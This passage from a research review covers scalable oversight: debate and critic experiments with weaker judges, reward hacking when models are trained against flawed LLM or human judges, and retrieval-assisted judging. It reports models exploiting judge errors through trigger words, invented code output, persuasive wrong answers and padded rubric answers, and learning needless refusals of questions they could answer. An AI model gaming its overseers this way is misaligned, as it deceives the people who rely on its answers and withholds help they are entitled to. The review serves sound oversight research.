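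Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became less accurate with more persuasive consultants and more accurate with more persuasive debaters. In a debate, the side with the right answer gained more from the extra persuasiveness.

But these judges hadn't read the story, and could have understood it if they had. When a debater quotes the decisive passage, the judge can see what it means. A patient who reads a quotation from a pharmacology paper may still not know whether it settles the argument. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their experts differed from their judges only in access to information, and that without verified quotations a debater could invent another version of the story.

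Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, with copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and graduate science, nothing was hidden from the judge. When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but giving the judge the article helped more. On the text tasks where nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 did a little better with debate than when answering alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro's result could have been chance. Gemma 7B did worse with debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

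Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, and found that judges were about as convinced when the model had picked a wrong answer as when it had picked the right one. In open debate, where a second model had to argue against the first model's choice, judges caught far more of the first model's wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. Overall accuracy was no higher than in open consultancy, and often lower. Judges in the two setups differed in the same way as overseers A and B.

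### A critic for an answer the judge can see

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a form of debate in which a model proposes a solution and a second copy of it, the critic, says whether the solution is right and why. Neither is assigned an answer to defend. The judge, a weaker model, sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, with nothing hidden from it, then accepts or rejects the solution. The tasks are 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Both sets of tasks have reliable answer keys.

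The table gives the change in macro-F1, in percentage points. The first comparison is between a full debate and open consultancy, and the second is between a solution with one critique and the solution alone. The figures in brackets are the shares of problems each model solves by itself.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Debate over consultancy | Critique over solution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
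| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 | +2.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 | +14.0 |

Debate helped three judges a lot, and the changes for the other two were small enough to be chance. Where debate helped, the judge's false acceptances fell by 7 to 10 points and its false rejections hardly changed. One critique was enough, because the later rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts. A second model that only defended its own solution could not replace a critic. On code, it made no clear difference to one judge and made the other worse.

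The judges that gained had critics that were better than they were at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings without a gain, critic and judge were about equally good at this. The difference in solving ability doesn't explain which judges gained. On code, the judge that gained was 9 points behind its critic in solving ability, and one that gained nothing was 13 points behind.

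Those two judges also mostly stopped checking solutions themselves when a critic was present. In a review of transcripts with correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and in 16% to 31% with one. In the rest of the cases with a critic, it mostly summarised what the critic had said. Both problems appeared in the same two of only five pairings, so it is impossible to tell which one prevented the gain.

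In the three successful pairings, the judges usually did check, but their scores were within 3 points of the critic's, so a judge that copied the critic's verdict would have done about as well. The experiment therefore shows that a weak judge can use a better-informed critic, but not that it would notice when the critic is wrong. The critics erred mostly by endorsing wrong solutions.

### Gaps that are too narrow or too wide

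When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the gain from debate over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Debate worked as well as before, but the new judge did better without it, scoring 80 on the solution alone compared with 66 for the old judge. The original instructions had also made the old judge too sceptical of solutions presented without a critic. Simpler instructions cut its gain from debate to 7.3 points, which is probably a fairer estimate. With both the stronger judge and the simpler instructions, the gain was 1.9 points and could have been due to chance.

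*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that most LLM judges had little room for improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology, with no hidden text. The judges chose one statement from each pair before reading the debate and again afterward.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
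|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically clear. Most of the judges already knew the answers, so there was almost no expertise gap for debate to close. Gemma, by far the smallest model in the table, dropped to chance accuracy. Apparently it couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones and abandoned answers it had known before the debate.

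A wide gap in solving ability doesn't always prevent a judge from benefiting, though. Gemini 3 Flash solved an eighth of the puzzles and still gained 14 points. On a puzzle, the critic can point to a square that the proposed rule gets wrong, and the judge can check it. In code, the critic can name an input on which the program fails. A lay judge of a medical debate often has nothing comparable to check.

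### Models that settle their own disagreement

When a judge can't decide between two expert models, the models may be able to resolve the disagreement themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. Each model reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why. The discussion ends when the models agree or after five rounds. A weak judge then reads it and answers the question.

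The two pairs of strong models were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. The table averages accuracy over both pairs and both judges. "Separate cases" means the judge read each model's argument but the models never interacted.

| Questions | Judge alone | Separate cases | Debate | Discussion | Stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
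| GPQA | 24% | 56% | 57% | 71% | 63% |
| SuperGPQA (285 graduate subjects) | 17% | 59% | 52% | 66% | 69% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17% | 55% | 38% | 49% | 62% |
| Average | 20% | 57% | 49% | 62% | 65% |

Discussion beat debate by 13 points on average, but the judge, GPT-4o-mini, contributed almost nothing to that gain. When the models agreed, it deferred to them, accepting their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The result therefore mostly measures how often two strong models persuade each other of the right answer. An overseer who knew which model was stronger would have scored slightly higher by accepting its first answer every time.

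Discussion between models can also lead to less accurate answers than the better model gives alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude was right on 64% of the questions where it and GPT-4o disagreed. After discussion, the judges were right on about 38%, because the models had often agreed on the wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. Their method assumes that the models reason honestly, and a judge who accepts any consensus has no protection if they don't.

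For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, the researchers added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the judges by their unaided accuracy. Compared with debate, discussion raised accuracy by 6.3 points for the weakest judges and lowered it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. These figures are rough because each averages only three comparisons. The direction makes sense, because a judge that accepts the consensus does equally well however much it knows, while a judge that can follow the arguments learns from seeing them contested.

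### Whether the truth has an advantage

Irving and colleagues' case for debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) extends the theory with worst-case guarantees for a class of sufficiently stable problems. Experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues found that debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer. But in Khan's study the debaters could prove their claims with quotations, and in Kenton's the advantage did not clearly grow with the debaters' skill.

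The benefit of debate can disappear when the judge can't check the decisive claim. In Jiang and colleagues' debates on Humanity's Last Exam, one of the two debaters was always right, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. The judges scored 38%, which means they must have either preferred the wrong debater or rejected both. They scored 55% when they read the models' separate cases instead, so the exchange seems to have lowered their accuracy.

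People did somewhat better in Carro and colleagues' study, which recruited 507 non-experts for its five experiments. Before reading anything, about half held a false belief about the general topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Reading a debate raised the share of right choices from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The gain from debate is unlikely to be due to chance, but the starting point was below 50%, so people who merely became unsure and guessed would also have improved. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and for a group that size 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight on the confident ones, gave the right answer 65.3% of the time.

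Style can also sway a verdict, whichever side is right. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story the judges hadn't read. Both debaters had to keep to the story's facts. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study was too small to show an effect for any single trick. It also used only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six LLM judges, so ordinary rhetoric may matter less. The effects might cancel out if both sides used the same tricks, but the researchers changed only one side at a time.

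A truthful critic doesn't help if it misses the flaw. Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of their main experiment after some pilot debates failed in this way. In one, the proposer gave a wrong answer to a problem about sharing out sweets, and the critic called the derivation sound. In another, the final answer was right but depended on an unproved claim about which sequence was optimal. The critic accepted that claim and went on to check the arithmetic.

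## What training does with an uninformed judge's verdicts

In the previous section, some critics endorsed wrong solutions and the judge agreed with them. In an evaluation, each such mistake adds one false acceptance to the count, but when the verdict is used as a reward, training makes answers like the accepted one more common. This is true whether the verdict comes from a debate, a single LLM judge or a person.

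Most of the studies below use the same training method. The model writes several answers to a question, and the judge scores each one. The algorithm then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely, whether or not the scores were deserved.

Suppose 1% of wrong answers open with a certain phrase, and a judge accepts those but rejects all other wrong answers. In an evaluation, the judge accepts 1% of wrong answers. In training, the judge gives full marks every time the model uses the phrase, so the model uses it more and more, and the judge may end up accepting nearly every answer.

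### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Random errors do much less harm. With overseer B from the first section as the judge, a right answer would score 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.4, so training would still favor right answers, but with a weaker signal.

This holds only if every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. In one study they cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct.

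*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in a perfect checker of arithmetic answers. When trained with the correct checker, the model reached about 86% accuracy. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64%. When the word was "python", accuracy fell below 1%, because the model learned to write code and invent the code's output. The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. Rejecting correct answers in one format did little lasting harm, since the model switched to another format.

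### Approval without accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training of this kind also fools people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's ratings to build a reward model, which then scores answers during training. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to judge the answer. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to test each one. Training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate a hurried tester.

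| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

When Wen and colleagues trained models on evaluators' verdicts, the outputs barely became more correct. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

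Later work cast doubt on the passage results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward model had never seen the passage, and that the model in training had seen too short an extract to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. When they reran one of the two passage experiments with the full text, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the other experiment or repeat the human evaluation. They also found that the software had cut off about 30% of the programming problems, but doubted that this explained most of the effect in the programming experiment.

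Wen's team replied to the critique in a version of it on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* They said they had withheld the passage to imitate people with no time to check a long text, and that popular training software often shortens inputs.

This training setup shows what can happen when a judge lacks the facts, though the critics are right that a careful developer would not train a model this way. The model usually couldn't find the right answer and the judge couldn't recognise it, so the model could increase its reward mainly by arguing more persuasively. Its arguments then convinced people who had the passage but little time.

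### LLM judges as the reward

LLM judges can produce the same pattern. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3-4B judged its own answers to school arithmetic problems and trained on its verdicts. Zhou had it answer without reasoning first, which held its accuracy at about 20%. During training, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy did not improve. Judges from other companies also accepted more of its wrong answers after training, and 55% of those wrong answers passed even when three different models all had to approve.

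The judge can overstate the model's accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. When the model was allowed to reason and got 84% of answers right, the judge overstated its accuracy by only about 9 percentage points.

Having the judge commit to its own answer before giving a verdict cut false acceptance from 72% to 1%. The benefit depends on whether the judge can answer correctly, as in Lin and colleagues' evaluations, and this judge could solve about 93% of the problems by itself.

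*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) examines whether that pace depends on the judge's skill or on its lead over the model being trained. Wang trained small models against several judges on similar problems, in 12 pairings. The judges came to accept more answers, but the models' accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points and often fell. Qwen2.5-7B, the judge best at telling right answers from wrong ones, ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers, while the others accepted 76% to 99%.

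Better judges were fooled less, but 12 pairings of judge and model were too few to separate the effect of a judge's skill from the effect of its advantage over the model. The judge was at least as large as the model in all but one pairing, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that know less than the model they judge.

### Medicine, science and law

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions, with an LLM judge awarding points from a rubric. Three leading models then checked the points that the trained model had newly gained. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these points that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed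 with the three models on 83% of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%, a difference that gave little indication of how much their results would differ when used as rewards.

Training with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, didn't solve the whole problem. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers 86% of the time when it used the rubric, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model's answers 78% of the time. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and the trained model's answers had grown longer and contained more false claims.

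Training raised a small model's rubric score on HealthBench from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, such as whether the answer clearly told someone to seek emergency care, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes part of this drop to the way rubrics add up points, which let the model make up for a missed emergency with many easy points.

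The researchers then grouped the criteria, so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it and avoided a named failure. This raised the second score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's. An LLM rather than a clinician applied the criteria throughout.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* reports more reassuring results from training small models on medical, legal and financial tasks with a range of LLM judges. Models trained with Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive judge, scored on average within one point of those trained with the best judge. But one very weak judge left the smallest model worse than before training. The final scores also came from LLMs that applied rubrics and added up the points, so a model could have scored well by collecting easy points while giving worse advice.

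In law, the clearest failures involve simpler rewards. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used a formula that rewarded surface features of legal writing, such as citations and Latin terms. The reward rose steadily while accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 50% to 7%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model had presumably stopped giving usable yes-or-no answers, a behavior the paper's subtitle calls strategic abstention. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the model also exploited a constant reward for citing genuine statutes. Changing the reward on a schedule led to a lower citation reward but better legal work.

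### How twelve verdicts cost a whole category

A judge's false rejections can spread too. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of acceptance was above one half. Each of the 814 runs trained a model on 750 questions and then tested it on roughly 750 others. The graders included an answer key, LLM judges and artificial graders whose errors the researchers chose.

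Verdicts on individual answers had little effect on the model's answers to other questions. One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After the model was trained on its verdicts, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, because the model had memorised which wrong answers it accepted. On new questions, the grader accepted only 35% to 36% of the model's wrong answers, the rate expected by chance.

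Training on correct verdicts didn't help much on new questions either. Yue and Vance compared the trained models with an untrained model that answered each question 32 times and abstained where its answers disagreed most. Models trained with the answer key were no better than the untrained model at choosing which new questions to answer. Training with the best-informed graders corrected only about one in a hundred answers to new questions.

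A doubt about a whole kind of question did spread. At their normal setting, the LLM judges accepted too many wrong answers, so the researchers made them stricter. At the strictest setting, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted only answers it rated more than 98% likely to be right. It rejected Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic because it rated that answer only 96% likely.

The training set had 17 questions about capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known, but only 1% of the present-day capitals. It hadn't forgotten the former-state capitals, since it got 94% of the refused ones right when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

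The judge rejected 11 of 12 right answers to this kind of question, so a right answer earned 0.08 on average, compared with 0.5 for "I don't know". The model has no judge to consult on a new question, so its response depends on its own confidence and the kind of question.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on those twelve training answers. The table shows how many of the unseen capitals of former states Llama then refused to name.

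| Right answers rejected, out of 12 | Grader that accepts 35% of answers | Grader that accepts as many answers as the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 5% |
| 4 | 85% | not reported |
| 12 | 97% | 90% |

Llama also refused more often than its reward justified. With four of the twelve rejected, right answers still earned 0.67 on average, more than "I don't know" earned, yet Llama refused most of the category. The 31% is rough because it averages two runs, at 9% and 54%.

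Ignorance was only part of the reason the judges rejected right answers. On another set of questions, the Qwen judge could itself answer two-thirds of those where it had rejected Llama's right answers. Because the threshold was strict, mild doubt was enough for it to reject an answer.

### Why the usual figures hide the loss

The twelve answers came from 1.6% of the training questions, so losing the whole category would lower accuracy by less than two points on a test with the same mix. The abstention rate doesn't reveal the loss either. Among models that abstained equally often, for every 100 new questions, those trained with strict judges refused 25.5 that they knew the answer to, and those trained with random rejections refused 26.6. The judges changed which questions the models refused, so the loss appears only when someone breaks refusals down by type of question.

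A less strict judge reduced the problem without removing it. When the Qwen judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama's overall score stayed close to its score with the lenient judge, and it gave only a third as many wrong answers, but it still refused 42% of the questions about former-state capitals. A strict majority vote of five judges was no safer. The judges shared a doubt, and Llama lost 95% of the category as a result.

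Yue and Vance then removed the judge. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, they rewarded that answer; otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". On new questions, models trained this way scored within 0.2 points on a 100-point scale of those trained with the answer key, and refused only about 10% of the questions about former-state capitals.

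This is less impressive than it sounds, because the answer key for one of the three question sets rejected more than a third of right answers over differences in wording. On the other two sets, the model's own vote scored an average of 1.2 points below the key. The vote also rewards any mistake the model makes consistently. One model was so overconfident on one set that it needed a stricter cut-off, and choosing the right cut-off requires some labelled answers.

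### Persuasive errors and needless refusals

Wen and colleagues' models learned to win approval for wrong answers, while Yue and Vance's learned to withhold right ones. Making a judge stricter can replace the first problem with the second. After training with the lenient Qwen judge, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key. Training with the strict judge led Llama to withhold correct answers about capitals.

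Persuasive errors spread to new questions in one study, while rewarded errors did not in the other. The two results are compatible because a model can use a persuasive style on any question but a memorised answer only on the question it was learned for. When Yue and Vance used a grader that rewarded long answers, long answers spread to new questions in all eight runs.

False rejections also did more harm here than in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic tasks, where a model could avoid rejection by writing the same correct answer in another format. This judge rejected correct answers to a certain kind of question, so the only safe reply was "I don't know".

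Neither study shows how often this happens when developers train frontier models. Both used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one source of reward at a time, whereas a developer may combine judges, answer keys and human ratings. Yue and Vance also used short factual answers and a penalty that kept the models close to their starting versions. When they tried a task about refusing requests, the judges' rejections did not cluster by category, so they could not determine whether their result extends beyond short factual answers.

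With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, neither model lost any of the capitals. But Sonnet was far stronger than the models it was training, and there may be no judge that much stronger than a frontier model.

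## Giving the judge documents and search

A judge that knows less than the system can still look things up. Researchers have given LLM judges source articles, laws, clinical guidelines and access to a search engine. This should help when the judge lacks a fact, as long as somebody has written it down and the judge can find it.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

In most of these methods, the judge splits the answer into separate claims, finds evidence for each one, decides whether the evidence supports the claim, and combines the results into a verdict.

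An influential early version is SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2024). An LLM breaks a long answer into single facts and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone. It then writes search queries for each fact, reads the results, and labels the fact supported, unsupported or irrelevant. According to *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025), Wei's team found that SAFE sometimes did better than non-expert human raters. Doing better than non-experts is a weak standard for a judge in a specialist subject.

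A real question to South Korea's fire agency, from the collection built for *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), shows how the steps can go wrong. Someone asked how to measure the floor area of a storey with an open-air corridor, to decide whether the storey counts as "windowless", which would bring extra requirements such as sprinklers. Suppose an AI system replies that a storey is windowless if its openings total no more than 1/30 of its floor area, and that floor area stops at the inner walls.

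A search for "windowless floor" finds the fire-safety decree with the 1/30 rule, so the first claim passes. But that decree takes its definition of floor area from a building decree, which defines it as the area within the centrelines of walls and columns. A checker will catch the mistake only if it follows the reference and reads the building decree.

Combining the results is also hard. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, all true, and the checker accepts each true claim 95% of the time, independently. If one failed check is enough to reject the answer, the checker will reject 64% of such answers (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the score is instead the share of claims with support, an answer with 19 harmless true claims and one that recommends a lethal dose can score 95%, so someone has to know which claims the reader's safety depends on.

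### Which documents help

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, an October 2026 paper from the company Hosho, varied only what a judge saw. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for errors in 632 sentences from news summaries, about half of which contained an error.

| Shown with the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
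| Source article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Without evidence, the judge called most sentences wrong. With the article, it didn't find more errors, but it flagged fewer correct sentences.

The human-written reference summary did not help the judge. Two accurate summaries of the same article can include different facts. If the article gives the cause of a fire and the number of people hurt, but the reference mentions only the cause, a judge with only the reference finds no support for a true sentence about the injuries. A judge with both texts could check the article, but mostly behaved as if it had only the reference. The researchers suspect that comparing two short texts is easier than finding the right passage in a long one, though they didn't test this.

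On questions with a single right answer, the order was reversed. Balanced accuracy was 0.919 with a reference answer, 0.852 with a passage containing the relevant facts, and 0.645 with neither. A correct answer to such a question has to match the reference, so a mismatch is a sign of error. Part of the reference's lead is automatic, because the correct answers repeated it. The judge rejected only 4% of correct answers with the reference, compared with 15% with the passage. It caught only slightly more wrong answers with the reference (88%) than with the passage (85%).

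Most medical and legal advice is more like a summary than a quiz answer, since several good replies are possible. Giving a judge one doctor's model reply as evidence is therefore risky. These results come from one judge, one set of summaries and one set of questions, but they held up in two more runs of the reference experiments.

A more expensive judge did not make up for a missing document. Three judges assessed 1,100 claims, each labelled by whether a particular document supported it. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, even though Claude Opus 4.8 cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is limited evidence about expertise, because general knowledge can't reveal what a particular document contains. The result is relevant to checking a discharge summary against a patient's notes, but a stronger judge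 may already know whether a claim about pharmacology is true.

The choice of judge mattered more when a system revised its answers in response to the judge's complaints. On the single-answer questions, 77% of a small model's answers were right before any feedback. That share was 73% after feedback from Gemini without the passage, and 78% after feedback from Gemini with it. Feedback from Claude Haiku 4.5 with the same passage raised the share by about 16 points. Feedback improved the answers only when the judge had the passage, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 used the passage well.

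Giving the judge the wrong document can be worse than giving it none. When judging answers written from retrieved passages, Gemini made 12.4 false complaints per correct answer with no source, 7.5 with the right source, and 20.9 with a source for another question, counting every complaint over three readings. Mixing the right source with up to ten irrelevant documents did much less harm, lowering the share of errors found by only 2 to 5 points.

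Once the judge has the right passage, comparing an answer with it can take very little knowledge. A small model that only tests whether one text follows from another found 93% of the errors in this kind of answer, slightly more than Gemini did, and raised fewer false alarms. But when summaries reworded their source, it wrongly flagged 92% of the correct ones.

### How much search adds

Findeis and colleagues gave judges a fact-checker based on SAFE. They had GPT-4o-mini write pairs of long factual answers, then planted errors in one answer from each pair. The judge had to pick the answer without the planted errors.

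| Judge | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |

The non-expert human raters were right 77% of the time when they didn't call a tie. The detailed prompt, which among other things told GPT-4o to write its own answer first, gave most of the improvement that search did, so GPT-4o probably already had many of the facts and needed prompting to use them, as in *Do Before You Judge*. Search might add more in subjects where the judge has little knowledge. But planted factual errors are also the easiest kind to find by checking claims one at a time.

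Running code helped the judge more than searching the web did. On hard programming problems, the judge with the detailed prompt chose the correct program only 38% of the time, apparently because it favored the style of GPT-4's faulty programs. A tool that ran the programs raised this to 72%. Running a program tests it directly, whereas the judge has to interpret a web page and assess whether it is reliable. The fact-checking tool did not separately check the pages' reliability.

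In medicine, judges do well when they are given the right source and only have to compare it with a claim. *MedProbeBench* (2026) had GPT-4.1 decide whether cited references supported clinical claims. On 200 claim-reference pairs, GPT-4.1's kappa with the majority verdict of three senior medical experts was 0.79. If the reported precision is for the "supported" verdict, the experts judged about 13% of the claims GPT-4.1 passed to be unsupported.

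*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) narrows the task further. Its judge must assess a claim using only a quotation from a clinical guideline, not its own knowledge. If the quotation doesn't fully support the claim, the judge has to say whether the claim overstates the quotation or adds something new. A judge can do this with little medical training, but a claim can pass even if a newer guideline has replaced the one it quotes.

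Results were worse on harder material. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), two biotechnology students and two LLM judges graded 100 outputs about biomedical claims, chosen to include many difficult cases. The four agreed poorly on every part of the rubric, and one LLM judge agreed very little with either student. The researchers therefore used the students' shared ratings as their main result. Two students are also a weak standard, so the low agreement doesn't show which of the four was wrong.

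### Finding the source that settles the question

In practice the judge has to find the right source, which can take the expertise that the judge lacks. The person asking about the corridor used the words "windowless floor", but the deciding rule was in a building decree about measuring areas. Chae and colleagues tested search on 876 real questions that fire officers had answered with citations. The better of two modern search models found 54% of the relevant provisions in its first ten results and 73% in its first fifty. Following the citations between provisions raised these figures only to 55% and 75%.

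The misses made the answers less accurate. A GPT-4o judge marked 25% of GPT-4o's answers correct when the model had no documents, 44% when it had the top five search results, and 59% when it had the provisions that the officers cited. These scores are for writing answers rather than judging them, but a judge that had to find the law itself would work from the same incomplete search results.

A judge could at least decline to give a verdict when something is missing. Chae and colleagues tested whether models do this, using 3,395 multiple-choice questions that each required two linked provisions. When they withheld one provision, the right choice was "cannot be answered". GPT-4o chose it 72% of the time, and four other models chose it 43% to 54% of the time. Further training on legal texts made two of those models better at answering with both provisions but less likely to choose "cannot be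 answered" when one was missing. All five models are fairly old, so newer ones may do better.

An overseer also has to know which source has authority. South Korea split its fire-safety code into two new codes in 2022, and Chae and colleagues report that commercial search engines often rank pages about the old code first because those pages have years of clicks. A fire officer would recognise the old code at once, but to a lay overseer or an LLM judge, the page looks official and appears to confirm the claim.

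Using one LLM to pick the evidence and another to approve it may not solve this. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) found in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* that LLM judges were more lenient than people about whether a search result was relevant, and that they favoured results ranked by other LLMs. They also cite a study in which most of the LLM judges tested were prone to accept irrelevant passages with query words inserted at random.

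The quality of a search is hard to grade. In *FaithMed* (2026), two Gemini models scored how a medical model worked through each question. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.62 on how well it framed the question, 0.54 on how it applied the evidence, and only 0.41 on how it looked for evidence. Because the two graders are related models, their agreement with a physician could be even lower.

### Non-experts with the official answer

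People without expertise can grade specialist answers consistently if an expert has already answered the question. Two members of Chae's team, neither with legal expertise, independently marked GPT-4o's answers to the fire-safety questions as correct or incorrect. They had the fire agency's official answer and the relevant law, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.88. PRBench's experts reached only 0.59, though on much more open-ended answers.

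The 0.88 measures only the two graders' agreement with each other, and no lawyer or fire officer checked their marks. The officers had also already found the law and applied it to the case, which is the hard part. The result is useful for benchmarks, where one official answer can be used to mark many systems, but it doesn't help an overseer with a question that no expert has answered.

A GPT-4o judge that saw the official answer but not the law agreed with the human marks 88.3% of the time (a kappa of about 0.74). It accepted only 3% of the answers that the human graders had marked incorrect, but rejected 15% of those they had marked correct. Many of the answers it wrongly rejected gave more detail than a brief official reply, and the human graders could look up that detail in the law. The reference summaries caused the same problem, because the judge treated anything missing from the reference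 as a fault.

### When every claim checks out

Recchia and colleagues tried a version of SAFE on the kind of specialist questions their freelancers had researched. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered a clinical, legal or Lojban question and listed the facts that mattered for choosing between the two options. A filter removed any statement that a web search couldn't verify, SAFE checked the rest, and Claude used the results to make a final choice. This method was no more accurate than asking a model directly.

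The researchers didn't establish why, but the design suggests a reason. A legal answer can state two rules correctly and apply the wrong one to the case. Both rules would pass the check, and the filter would probably remove the false claim that the chosen rule governs the case. No web page discusses the invented patient or contract in the question. Claude also chose which facts to check, so it might never search for a point it had overlooked when answering. The freelancers had a similar problem, and grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after searching.

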